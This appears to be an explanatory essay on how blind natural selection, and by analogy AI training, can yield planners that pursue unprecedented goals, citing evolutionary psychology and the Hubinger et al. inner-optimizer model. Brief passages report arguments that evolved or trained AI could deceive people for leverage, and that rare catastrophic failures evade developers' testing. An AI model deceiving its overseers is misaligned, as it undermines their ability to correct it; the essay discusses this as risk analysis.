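# How blind selection produced foresightful agents able to pursue one-off goals

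## What does it mean that selection is blind and its products are not?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread or die out according to how well their carriers reproduce. It has no plan and does not represent the future. Yet it has produced animals that appear to anticipate one another's moves, and humans, who routinely pursue outcomes that have never happened before. Philosophers and biologists have debated since Darwin's time how this could happen. The question has recently entered debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), because AI training also depends on repeated feedback. People who disagree about those dangers draw opposite lessons from what evolution produced.

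### The dispute

In a spring 2026 lecture at Brown University, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that almost no current AI agents (systems that take actions in the world) can predict the effects of their actions, and that acting without this ability might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). On this account, the agents lack a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to actions. The claim about current agents is open to dispute, but it raises the more basic question of how much harm a system with no world model could do.

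Pathogens suggest that blind selection can achieve a great deal without producing foresight. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", meaning systems that copy themselves with inherited variations. They argue that an organism can harm or manipulate another without being more intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press statement on their paper, gives their example of the rabies virus, which exploits its mammalian hosts. The virus does this without a brain or any ability to predict.

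The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), grants that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting anything, but replies that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. More generally, a process that improves by repetition can get better at things that happen again and again, such as infecting a host or surviving an antibiotic. Humanity could be destroyed only once, so the process would have no earlier cases to improve on and could cause that destruction only by accident.

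One reply is that natural selection is blind too, yet it produced people, who can aim at things that happen once. An earlier Boudry essay on the same dispute, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, includes an example that supports this reply: human ancestors drove several species of large animal to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Boudry treats this as an exception, a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and some large, dumb ones, and expects any runaway AI to face capable, obedient AI instead. But the exception still matters, because intelligence is what made it exceptional. Those hunters probably didn't intend to cause extinctions, but people did set out to rid the world of smallpox and succeeded. Boudry mentions it as the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated.

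The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, differ from him mainly over how near the danger is. They disagree more deeply about where a dangerous aim could come from. Boudry allows two ways for a drive for dominance to arise: somebody programs it in, or thousands of generations of selection without human breeders produce it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. The human case is directly relevant because nobody programmed the wish to eradicate smallpox into people, and no ancestor left more children by fulfilling it.

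### How selection works without looking ahead

In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990) give natural selection four ingredients: organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, designs vary, and some designs reproduce faster than others because of the differences between them. A colony of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic shows all four. A few cells happen to carry a mutation that lets them pump the drug out. The cells without the pump die or divide slowly, while the cells with it keep dividing and pass it on to their descendants. After enough rounds, nearly every cell has the pump, although nothing in the colony ever represented the antibiotic or the advantage of surviving it.

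The mutation did not arise because the colony needed it, either. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) writes that selection "can only filter". If a suitable variant turns up, selection will tend to keep it, but which variants turn up does not depend on which would be suitable. Dennett quotes the geneticist Richard Lewontin: "The dynamics of natural selection does not include foresight". One of Dennett's examples is a snail with a parasite that castrates its hosts. The snails may evolve a defence. If they don't, the parasites may wipe out both the snails and themselves, or the two may settle into a long, uneasy cycle. Theory guarantees none of these outcomes. This slightly changes how to read Boudry's point about parasites, since when parasites spare their host populations, no mechanism in the process looked ahead and held them back.

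In this report, a *blind process* is one that keeps what has worked so far and represents no future outcome. (Boudry uses "blind" more narrowly, for selection without human breeders.) *Foresight* means arriving at an action by representing its likely results before they happen. A *planner* is a system that compares several courses of action by their predicted results.

Tooby and Cosmides recall that George Williams, in a 1966 book, criticised biologists who wrote as if adaptations could evolve to meet the demands of the geological future. They extend the criticism to the present, because an organism receives its genes at conception, and the selection that shaped those genes could not have been guided by anything the organism meets later. If its behaviour suits today's conditions, that is because they resemble past ones.

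### Competence without a designer's understanding

In 1868 R. B. MacKenzie, a hostile critic of Darwin, objected that the theory put Absolute Ignorance in the place of Absolute Wisdom. If Darwin was right, MacKenzie wrote, a maker could produce a flawless machine without knowing how to build one. He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" and meant it as a refutation. Dennett's *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) accepts MacKenzie's description as a fair summary of what Darwin discovered, and compares it with a second inversion, by the mathematician Alan Turing. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and the people who held the job, many of them women with mathematics degrees, understood arithmetic. Turing saw that this understanding was unnecessary, because a machine with no knowledge of numbers can do perfect arithmetic by following rules for manipulating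 symbols.

The larva of the caddis fly builds a sieve that catches food from running water. The sieve's features have good reasons behind them, much like those of a lobster trap. The makers of lobster traps can state most of their reasons, and one of them wrote some down in a patent application. But nobody ever had the reasons for the sieve in mind, since the larva doesn't know them and selection arrived at the design without representing them. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". A newly hatched cuckoo acts on one when it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, since it gains food by a routine whose point it need not understand.

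Human beings are different in that they represent reasons, their own and other people's. Dennett illustrates the difference with the adaptive landscape, a diagram in which each position represents a design and the height at that position represents the design's success. A population under selection climbs whatever hill it is on. If there is a higher hill across a valley, selection will not normally take the population there, because the first steps lead down. People are products of this same mindless process, but a person who can draw the landscape can see the higher hill and look for a way to reach it.

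In the earlier essay, Dennett finds only differences of degree between selection and an intelligent designer, because some engineers are dull and habit-bound, and they too can adopt only the solutions that happen to occur to them. This seems right about how candidate designs arise, but it is less persuasive about how they are rejected. An engineer can reject a bridge on paper, whereas selection can reject a design only after some organism has lived with it. This difference is large when the design has to cope with an event that nobody survives.

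### What rarity costs

A short calculation shows how strongly selection depends on repetition. Suppose a gene reduces its carriers' reproduction by 0.1% in every generation, perhaps because it builds a protective tissue that takes energy to maintain. The gene raises its carriers' reproduction by 50% in any generation when a certain event strikes the whole population. How often must the event occur for the gene to spread?

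Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the quantity to average is its logarithm. Compared with non-carriers, carriers multiply by 0.999 in an ordinary generation and by 0.999 × 1.5 in a stricken one. If the event strikes a fraction *p* of generations, the long-run average of log growth is

ln(0.999) + *p* × ln(1.5) ≈ −0.0010 + 0.405 *p*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than about 0.0025, or roughly once in 400 generations. With human generations of 25 years, that is once in 10,000 years. If the event comes every 300 generations, the carriers fall to 74% of their starting relative number between events and then rise to 111%. If it comes every 600 generations, they fall to 55% and recover only to 82%, and their relative number drops further with each cycle.

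If the event has never happened, *p* is zero and the gene only reduces reproduction. After ten thousand generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. A larger benefit does not help much, because selection depends on the logarithm of the benefit. A gene that multiplied reproduction a thousandfold during the event would still need the event about once in 6,900 generations to offset that reduction. Even an event that killed every non-carrier would favour the gene only if it was already present for unrelated reasons.

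The calculation assumes an infinite population. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* starts from the same rule (the highest average log growth is also the highest geometric mean) but also analyzes finite populations, where selection may be too weak to produce the best response to a rare environment. This depends on the population's size, how often the rare environment occurs and the size of the advantage. Stearns (2000) adds that when bad times are far apart, types that take no precautions can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. The threshold of 400 is therefore a guide to the long run but predicts poorly what will happen over any particular period.

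When populations do adapt to rare events, they adapt to the severity of past ones. In *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, simulated populations evolved under occasional floods. Almost all of them ended up nesting either on the ground, as if floods did not exist, or just above the level that the floods reached. Nesting higher than that had never brought an advantage, so a larger flood than any before would drown both kinds of population.

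These results all follow from the *recurrence requirement*: selection can build an adaptation only to conditions that repeat over many generations.

### Unique events and recurring kinds

An event counts as unique or recurring only relative to the features that some mechanism responds to. Each drought has its own dates, temperatures and dead trees, but drying soil recurs. A plant that closes the pores of its leaves when the soil dries responds to that feature and none of the others, so for this mechanism the newest drought is another case of an old kind. The requirement that events recur can't mean that they must repeat in full, because no event does, and that reading would rule out every adaptation.

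Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning depends on categories shaped by ancestral conditions, and that emotions such as fear sort each new situation into a class that our ancestors faced. In their view, a person "meets the present only as a version of the past". Their argument about where these categories came from leaves open how broad they are. Someone who sees an obstacle, a tool and a rival in an unprecedented situation is using very old categories, but may still do something entirely new with them.

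A *one-off goal* is a particular outcome that an agent represents and pursues although no past selection or reward favoured anything like it as such. Eradicating smallpox was one. Many steps of the campaign were familiar, such as travelling, persuading and keeping count, but they were organised around the goal of a world without the virus, and no outcome of that kind had ever helped anyone reproduce. Eating dinner is not a one-off goal, even if the dinner is unusual, because past selection favoured eating. The central puzzle is how a blind process could equip an agent to pursue one-off goals. The short answer is that the need to handle novelty can itself recur, so selection can favour an ability to meet it. Cosmides and Tooby call this ability to exploit the distinctive features of a novel situation *improvisational intelligence*.

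Human extinction is an extreme case of a unique event. A lineage that survives repeated droughts can pass on their effects, but extinction leaves no descendants to inherit anything.

### Training as a blind process

The people who train AI systems have foresight. The procedure they use has none. A modern system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. *Gradient descent* sets them. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error *L*, works out how *L* would change with a small change in each weight *w*, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

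new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*)

It then repeats this an enormous number of times. *Pretraining*, the first stage in making a language model, applies the method to human-written text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, the training program measures how far the prediction was from the actual fragment, and the weights shift slightly. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the system attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights shift to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

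Each of these needs repeated feedback. A situation that never occurs in training produces no error and no reward, so nothing pushes the weights toward handling it. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning often fails in situations nobody foresaw, whereas biological evolution has a better record of coping with a qualitatively unknown future. Human supervision does not remove the limit. Developers judge complex systems by their visible behaviour, as Müller and colleagues point out, and that makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. The likeness to evolution should not carry too much weight either, since animals also learn within their lifetimes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* calls the analogy a bad one for this reason.

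The *outer process*, which AI researchers also call the base optimizer, is the selection or training procedure that shapes an agent. An *inner agent*, or mesa-optimizer, is a product of that process which itself searches among actions for ones that serve a goal. Natural selection is an outer process, and a health official planning the last smallpox vaccinations is an inner agent. Tooby and Cosmides warn against confusing the two. They write that some minds contain parts that steer behaviour toward a represented state of the world, and that because selection also works by feedback, people wrongly conclude that organisms must be striving for whatever selection favours. Inferring that an agent has no aims because the process that produced it has none makes the same mistake.

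## How can a process that needs repetition build a mind that handles the unrepeated?

Selection can build responses only to conditions that recur, yet people often succeed by exploiting features unique to one situation. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, treat this as an unsolved problem in both evolution and computation. Any computing system, including a brain, works by applying rules, and a rule can apply to a case only after the case has been assigned to a class. If selection built the rules, it also built the classes, so they too can capture only conditions that recur. It seems to follow that an evolved brain can respond to a siege or a forest fire only as another instance of something old, and cannot act on the features that make it different from earlier ones.

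The amount of computation required makes the problem worse. Looser rules let a system cover more situations, but they also multiply the possibilities it must consider. An animal that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to choose from. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion, and Cosmides and Tooby think it explains why broad intelligence is so rare. By their count, only one lineage in four billion years has developed the kind humans have.

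### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby define a program as having *dedicated intelligence* when it is well designed for solving a target set of adaptive problems, meaning problems that ancestors met repeatedly and whose solution affected reproduction. Such programs can produce behavior that looks like foresight. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, which brings the mother back into breeding condition sooner. But mating starts a timer in the male's nervous system that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups several days before any of his own could be born. He doesn't have to represent fatherhood or a future litter to do this. An even simpler program makes a tick drop from its tree when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, so it usually lands on an animal whose blood it can drink. The tick's circuit runs straight from chemical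 sensors to motor nerves and contains no representation of a goal.

Improvisational intelligence adds components for exploiting transient or novel conditions. Cosmides and Tooby hold that, unlike the tick's intelligence, it must include explicitly represented goals. "Transient" here refers to the history of the species, not the life of the individual. A baby's first sunset is new to the baby but not to the species. Daylight varied in the same way throughout evolution, and the visual system corrects for it, so a banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset even though the evening light is far redder. Sodium lamps are new to the species as well, and under them the correction fails, so red, green and blue cars in a car park all look muddy brown.

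The main example of improvisation comes from the !Kung San, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. A !Kung hunter tips his arrows with poison from a single local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Many human groups have never used arrows, and many have lived nowhere near the beetle, so selection could not have built into our species a link between this larva and a successful hunt. The hunter relies on facts that are true only in one place and season. He can combine them because he sees the larva, the arrow and the antelope as members of wider classes, such as living things, projectiles and prey. A bison choosing grass, by contrast, relies on evolved mechanisms that work in much the same way wherever bison live. The example is slightly imperfect, since no hunter invents the whole technique alone and most of what he knows comes from other people.

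The Trojan horse is a purer case, although a legendary one. After ten years of ordinary fighting had failed, the Greeks took Troy with a hollow horse, a trick that could hardly have worked twice. Cosmides and Tooby point out that improvised tactics also have an advantage over evolved ones. Prey can evolve a defence against a method of attack used for thousands of generations, but not against one that has just been invented.

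### New combinations of old elements

Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody yet has a full account of how the ability to handle unrepeated problems evolved, and they call their own answers tentative. Their first answer is that a mind can combine many specialised systems. If one system deals with solid objects, another with living things and another with what other people believe, a mind with all three can solve more kinds of problem than a mind with only one. Specialised systems also make general rules of logic more useful. These rules contain no information about the world, so they are weak on their own, but specialised systems can supply them with a short list of relevant possibilities. However, a mind that combines many systems could still be limited to problems its ancestors faced repeatedly.

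Their next proposal, which explains more, is that each element of a situation is an instance of an ancient category, but the combination of elements can be unique. A person can think of the same man as a physical object, an animal, an agent with beliefs, somebody's son or a possible mate. As an object he can block a doorway, and as an agent he can believe a lie. The Greeks' plan was a new combination of familiar elements: a container, a gift, a gate and an enemy's false belief.

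A mind with 100 categories can combine five of them in more than 75 million ways. None of these combinations need ever have occurred during the mind's evolution, provided that selection built the categories and some rules for relating them. But no animal can examine 75 million possibilities before acting. In Cosmides and Tooby's account, the specialised systems and a dense store of local knowledge narrow the search. They say little about how, and they admit that it is easier to find examples of information flowing between specialised systems than to explain it.

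If Cosmides and Tooby's proposal is right, people should cope well with new arrangements of familiar elements and stall when an element is itself new. This prediction is testable, and Cosmides and Tooby think it is true, but they cite no experiment.

### Reasoning about what is not so

A mind that combines elements freely must be able to tell imagined combinations from real ones. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that animal minds began without this ability. In such a mind, any information present simply guides behaviour, and there is no point in storing anything false.

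A mind like this has difficulty with local knowledge even before it starts imagining things. "The mushrooms are edible" is useful to someone gathering food here but may kill someone gathering food three miles away, so the information needs a tag that limits it to this place. "Bo's arrows are back at camp" may be true only as a description of what Bo believes, in which case it predicts where Bo will look but misleads anyone who wants to fetch the arrows. Cosmides and Tooby use the term *scope syntax* for the tags and procedures that control where the mind may use each piece of information.

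They illustrate its use with a parent who is about to leave a knife near the edge of a counter and imagines it lying there. The imagined scene activates the same specialised systems that a real one would, including those for rigid objects, bodies and what small children want. Together, these systems produce the prediction that the baby will see the knife, reach for it and get hurt. For this to be useful, the parent's mind must not store the premise as a fact, since the knife is not yet at the edge. It must also mark the conclusion as something that could happen, or the parent would start looking for a bandage. The parent then puts the knife somewhere else, so the imagined injury that prompted the move never happens.

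A mind can also chain suppositions into plans. Cosmides and Tooby imagine an early human hunting a colobus monkey in a tree with one branch close to a neighboring tree. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape by the branch. If he crosses by the branch, the monkey will escape down the trunk. If the branch were gone, climbing the trunk would work. He can make that supposition true by breaking the branch, and then act on his conclusion by climbing. Deception needs the same ability, since a deceiver acts on a representation while knowing that it is false.

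This argument about design makes a good case that suppositional reasoning needs some way to keep suppositions apart from beliefs, but it does not show that brains use tags of this kind. Some evidence comes from child development. At about age four, children become able to report that a sponge painted like a rock looks like a rock but is really a sponge, and they begin to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that a single scope system may be maturing. The timing is consistent with this, but much else develops at that age.

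### From solving new problems to holding new goals

The goals discussed so far, such as catching food and keeping a child safe, are old ones. Cosmides and Tooby explain the pursuit of one-off goals by considering the intermediate steps in a plan. Zorro, the masked hero of adventure stories, plays the fool so that his enemies will not suspect him. Looking foolish is not rewarding in itself and serves his purpose only in these circumstances. Useful intermediate steps vary without limit, so selection could not have supplied a list of them. It could only favour a system able to work towards whatever state the current plan requires. They conclude that such a system will, as a by-product, be able to work out how to pursue a large range of seemingly arbitrary goals, including some that do nothing for reproduction.

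This differs from how other animals come to pursue useless things. A male robin will attack a tuft of red feathers because the tuft triggers a mechanism that evolved for fighting rivals. The robin is pursuing a very old goal but has mistaken the feathers for a rival. Zorro has not made that kind of mistake, and none of his ancestors had a mechanism for playing the fool that he could be misapplying.

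The argument is convincing about competence, because working out how to break a branch takes the same reasoning whatever the purpose. But to have a goal, an agent must also represent the outcome and be motivated to bring it about.

Scope syntax helps a mind represent goals. Cosmides and Tooby count "want" and "hope", along with "believe", among the operators that keep a thought separate from the facts. Anything that can follow "suppose that" can also follow "I want it to be the case that", so a mind that can suppose a world without smallpox has most of what it needs to represent that world as a goal.

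Motivation is the weak step in this explanation. A planner values an intermediate goal only for the end it serves, and the hunter has no further interest in the branch once he has the monkey. If this dependence were complete, people would pursue unprecedented outcomes only as a means to food, safety, status or the welfare of their kin, and would drop them when they stopped being useful. Cosmides and Tooby name two problems that the evolution of improvisation had to overcome: keeping it tied to adaptive goals, and getting inferences right often enough to be worth making. They do not explain how selection created that tie, or how firm it is. They imagine a man who spends all his time memorising the telephone book at the expense of nearly every other goal, but an imagined case cannot show how often improvisation serves goals that are not adaptive.

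The by-product argument therefore fairly directly supports the claim that blind selection can equip an agent to pursue one-off outcomes as means to old ends. This claim covers many cases, because the branch breaks whether or not the hunter values breaking it for its own sake. The argument also allows for the stronger claim that such an agent will come to value one-off outcomes for themselves, but gives no reason to expect it.

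Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) offer part of the answer in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. They propose that selection fixed a set of basic motives and left the means of satisfying them open. A hungry child may cry for a parent, copy somebody who has found food, stumble on a new source or make an elaborate plan, and learns which of these worked by feeling full. The motive also limits the search, because the child can ignore everything that has no bearing on food. Their list of evolved motives includes safety, love, social status and a sense of accomplishment, with particular projects and actions arranged beneath them in a hierarchy. This explains why student volunteers in psychology experiments will memorise lists of nonsense syllables for course credit, even though their ancestors never needed to do so.

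A sense of accomplishment rewards people for finishing whatever they set out to do, so it can attach to almost any project. The reward could have recurred for thousands of generations even though the projects never did. This would make the ambitious claim plausible, because the person would experience the project as worth completing even without any further use for it. However, Chiappe and MacDonald take their list of motives from personality theory, not from evidence about past selection, and a list this broad can fit any goal after the fact. A fairer test would offer people the same pay, praise and satisfaction for a different achievement and see whether they gave up the original one. If many refused, borrowed value would not fully explain why they pursued it.

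### What exactly has to recur?

Chiappe and MacDonald also reject the usual view that adaptations can respond only to recurrent problems. If that were true, they argue, there could be no adaptations for dealing with novel problems, yet people deal with them all the time. They therefore define an adaptation as a reliably developing trait that became standard in a species because its effects contributed to reproduction "with sufficient frequency over evolutionary time". In their view, the violent climate swings of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, favoured mechanisms for coping with the unpredictable.

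The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa goes further and treats novelty as a specialised domain of its own. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), he argues that general intelligence evolved to handle the few evolutionarily novel problems our ancestors faced, and that it has since become important everywhere by accident, because nearly everything in the modern world is novel. He identifies improvisational intelligence with *g*, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

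*General Intelligence* (Koenigshofer, 2017) argues that both theories contradict themselves. Kanazawa writes that non-recurrent problems could have shaped general intelligence if they happened "frequently enough", with a different problem each time, but the paper objects that something non-recurrent cannot be frequent. The other definition's phrase "sufficient frequency" has the same flaw, since it brings back the recurrence the definition was meant to remove.

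Koenigshofer is right that neither theory escapes the recurrence requirement, but the contradiction is less serious than it sounds. The gene in the earlier calculation could spread only if its emergency struck more often than about once in 400 generations. Keep the same cost and benefit, but suppose that there are a hundred different emergencies, each striking about once in 10,000 generations and never two at a time. A gene that helped with just one of them would die out. A gene that helped with all of them would pay off about once in 100 generations, and its average log growth would be

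ln(0.999) + 0.01 × ln(1.5) ≈ −0.0010 + 0.0041 = +0.0031

Over a thousand generations, carriers would increase about twentyfold relative to non-carriers. If the gene's drawbacks were four times as large, reducing fitness by about 0.4% per generation, its benefit would still just offset them. So the benefit has to recur, but the emergencies can be different every time, much as Kanazawa supposed.

The calculation assumes, however, that one mechanism helps in all hundred emergencies. This needs explaining, because a fire, a flood and a famine look nothing alike. A single mechanism could help in all three only if they had something in common at some level.

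### Recurring structure and novel detail

Koenigshofer's own theory says what they have in common. He writes every event or problem as

E = I + n

where *I* stands for relations that hold in every generation and *n* for details that are new each time. The plus sign is shorthand for "together with" and involves no arithmetic. Over thousands of generations the details differ and push selection in no consistent direction. The relations stay the same, so any gene that helps its carriers exploit them has an advantage again and again. He calls the relations left over by this process *distilled invariants*, and he names three: causality, similarity and predictive covariation, which means that some events reliably go with others. The theory extends a proposal by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued that genes come to embody enduring facts about the world, such as three-dimensional space and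 the cycle of light and dark.

One of Kanazawa's own cases shows how the scheme works. Lightning has set fire to a tree near a camp, the fire is spreading to the dry underbrush, and the people there must stop it or get away. Kanazawa remarks that lightning never strikes the same place twice, so the problem is guaranteed not to recur. Koenigshofer replies that the location belongs to *n*. The tree, the day's wind and the position of the nearest stream would also belong to *n*. Everything that makes the problem soluble depends on *I*. Lightning and fire go together, so someone who has seen both before knows what the strike may bring. This fire resembles earlier ones, so it will probably do to the camp what they did to the grass. Fire destroys what it reaches, and water or earth can put it out. The person may remember this from an earlier fire or discover it by throwing water or earth on the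 flames.

To reach the answer, the person used expectations that came from selection (that events have causes and that similar things behave alike), the learned fact that water puts out fire, and the sight of the stream. Koenigshofer argues that learning mechanisms evolve for this division of labour, and one of his best examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that navigates by the stars. A bunting inherits a tendency to look for the point around which the night sky turns, and then learns which star is there now. It cannot inherit knowledge of which star marks north, because a slow wobble of the Earth's axis changes the north star too quickly for selection to follow.

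General intelligence can thus handle novelty without being an adaptation to it, just as hands can type without being an adaptation to typing. Hands evolved to grasp and manipulate things, and a keyboard is one of the things they can manipulate. Koenigshofer accepts that his theory resembles the bundle that Cosmides and Tooby describe, but the specialised systems in his bundle deal with relations found in nearly every problem rather than with particular topics such as mates or predators.

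This is the best available explanation of why one mechanism could help with fire, flood and famine, but it claims too much in places. Koenigshofer writes that the invariants eliminate combinatorial explosion. But causes and similarities are everywhere, so expecting fires to have causes and effects does not direct anyone's attention to the stream rather than the colour of the bark. Something else must do that, perhaps the specialised knowledge that Cosmides and Tooby emphasise or the motives that Chiappe and MacDonald add. The formula also gives no rule for separating *I* from *n*. Any two events share something if the description is abstract enough, so a defender of the theory can always find a recurring structure afterwards. The theory becomes testable only when someone specifies the invariants in advance.

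The theory also deals mainly with how the world works and covers little about what people want. Koenigshofer suggests that people use imagination to preview the likely effects of their actions, and that this makes long-term goals possible. That would explain how a person can keep a distant outcome in mind and find a way to reach it, but not why the person chose that outcome.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

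Kanazawa's theory makes the clearest prediction. If general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty, then differences in *g* should predict how well people solve novel problems but not how well they solve problems that their ancestors also faced. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and three colleagues tested this with the Wason selection task, as he describes in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* The task presents four cards and a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and asks which cards to turn over to check the rule. Most people get this wrong. They do much better when the rule concerns cheating, such as under-age drinking, and many evolutionary psychologists take this as evidence of a specialised mechanism for catching cheats. Koenigshofer reports that *g* predicted reasoning even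 with evolutionarily familiar content, which counts against Kanazawa's division between novel and familiar problems. The result is less direct evidence of what selection built, because *g* describes differences between people, whereas an adaptation is usually something that nearly everybody has. People with identical reasoning mechanisms could still differ in speed or memory, which would make their scores on many tests correlate.

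Studies of brain damage and disability help to distinguish specialised mental systems from a general-purpose one. Cosmides and Tooby report that people with autism can say which of four sweets a character called Charlie is looking at, but often cannot say which one he wants, even when they reason well about machines, as one would expect if understanding other minds depends on a separate system. Chiappe and MacDonald cite patients with frontal lobe damage who scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of unfamiliar problems than people with similar acquired knowledge. These patients often understood an instruction but failed to act on it, which suggests that they had lost a shared resource for keeping goals active. The findings are compatible, and Cosmides and Tooby already allow for some general machinery among the specialised systems, so the disagreement is about how much improvisation depends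 on each.

Chiappe and MacDonald have the better evidence on that narrower question. In one study they cite, measures of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information over short periods, correlated with measures of reasoning at between 0.80 and 0.90. In another, *g* mattered when people began to learn a skill but stopped mattering once they had practised it enough, so long as the task stayed the same. We would expect this pattern if new problems draw on a common resource that familiar ones do not need. But these studies tested living people, and a resource that helps with new problems now may have evolved for some other reason.

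Chiappe and MacDonald also object that scope syntax emphasizes the wrong thing. They argue that intelligent people solve new problems by ignoring local detail and finding the underlying abstract relation, as when a scientist compares sound to waves in water. The objection is partly fair, but the Greeks at Troy needed both the abstract relation and the local detail. The idea of a container that hides its contents is abstract, but it was useful only because of what the Trojans believed about that particular horse.

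An experiment with truly strange objects could test Cosmides and Tooby's theory against Koenigshofer's. Cosmides and Tooby expect people to stall when the elements are new. Koenigshofer's theory predicts that people should cope as long as the objects follow regular patterns of cause and effect. He cites work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others in which young children inferred causes from patterns of events in new situations, and toddlers learned an abstract causal relation after only a few trials. These findings favour his theory, although toddlers in a laboratory are still dealing with solid objects and people, both ancient categories.

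The reverse experiment keeps the elements familiar and removes one of the invariants. Causes usually come shortly before their effects, and Chiappe and MacDonald note that they are hard to detect when they come much earlier. The exception is food poisoning, where a sick rat associates its illness with something it ate much earlier and ignores more recent lights and sounds. So general learning seems to depend on a regularity that holds almost everywhere, while a dedicated mechanism covers an exception that recurred often enough for selection to build one. This fits Koenigshofer's scheme well, and it is stronger evidence than most because the general mechanism fails where the theory implies it should.

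The theories also differ over when the ability arose and how many species should have it. Koenigshofer argues that recognizing causes and similarities was useful to animals long before the Pleistocene, so general intelligence should have evolved several times, in distant lineages. If early humans survived the climate swings by being clever, they must already have had the ability, and the swings can only have enlarged it. Chiappe and MacDonald likewise think human general intelligence elaborates on something many animals have. Cosmides and Tooby think other animals have a great deal of dedicated intelligence, but that human-like improvisation evolved only once.

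## When does selection favour a planner over fixed responses?

One mechanism that helps in a hundred different emergencies can be worth the resources it takes, even when a hundred separate mechanisms would not be. Selection still may not build it, because the same resources might benefit the lineage more if they went into improving its fixed responses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a founding text of the theory of inner agents, presents a small model of this choice. The paper is about machine learning and uses evolution as an illustration.

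### Tuning or search

The model measures optimization in bits. One bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits are enough to single out one design among 1,024. Suppose the outer process has *P* bits to spend, which in machine learning is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The agent will face *N* kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different response. If the outer process spends everything on tuning fixed responses, it has to divide the budget, and each situation gets *P*/*N* bits. Alternatively, it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building an agent that does *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. The agent only has to solve the situation in front of it, so nothing divides its *x* bits by *N*. The total for each situation is

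(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and Hubinger and colleagues assume that the outer process arrives at the *x* that makes this total largest.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and building *x* bits of search takes *f*(*x*) = *x*² bits. Search cannot exceed 100 bits, because building that much uses all of *P*. Below that limit, more search raises the total as long as the next bit takes fewer than *N* bits to build, which for this *f* holds until *x* reaches *N*/2.

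| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Bits per situation, fixed responses only | Best amount of search (*x*) | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With ten kinds of situation, search raises the total by 0.25%, and a small loss from running the search could cancel that gain. With 100 kinds, search adds 25%, and with 1,000 it multiplies the total by ten. With 200 or more kinds, the best policy is to spend the entire budget on search.

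The planner in the bottom row is still mediocre, bringing 100 bits to each situation, a tenth of what fixed responses achieve in the world with only ten situations. It wins in a varied world because fixed responses do so badly there. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of plants, whose built-in responses must be very simple because evolution has to spread its optimization over so many circumstances.

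The difference is greatest in a situation that never arose during the outer process. Fixed responses have not been tuned for it and can succeed only by luck, while the agent in the middle row still has its 50 bits of search. Hubinger and colleagues note that an inner agent can adjust to a new situation immediately, whereas the outer process can change the agent only afterwards. However, the model covers only competence, since *x* measures how well the agent searches, not what it searches for.

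### How far to trust the model

The result depends heavily on *f*, which Hubinger and colleagues leave unspecified. Suppose that search doesn't work until half the budget has gone into basic machinery, so that *f*(*x*) = 5,000 + *x*². With 100 kinds of situation, the best total with search falls to 75 bits, and fixed responses win with 100. Search becomes worthwhile only above about 141 kinds. If instead *f* doubles with each additional bit of search, search is still worthwhile, but only in small amounts. With 1,000 kinds of situation, the best amount is about 10 bits, which gives a total of 19 bits, compared with 10 for fixed responses.

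The model also assumes that *f* does not depend on *N*, on the grounds that a search procedure looks much the same whatever it searches through. *N* is vague, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, because the same world can contain many situations when described in detail and few when described broadly. Koenigshofer's distinction between recurring relations and new details adds to this problem. Two forest fires differ in many details, but one fixed response, such as moving away from smoke, may be good enough for both. The relevant count is therefore the number of different responses needed, which may be far smaller than the number of situations. The case for search is strongest when situations need different responses that the same procedure can find.

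The formula also assumes that bits of tuning and bits of search are worth the same, since it adds them together. But selection tests a response against the real world, while a planner tests it against its own predictions, which may be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy one with many questionable assumptions.

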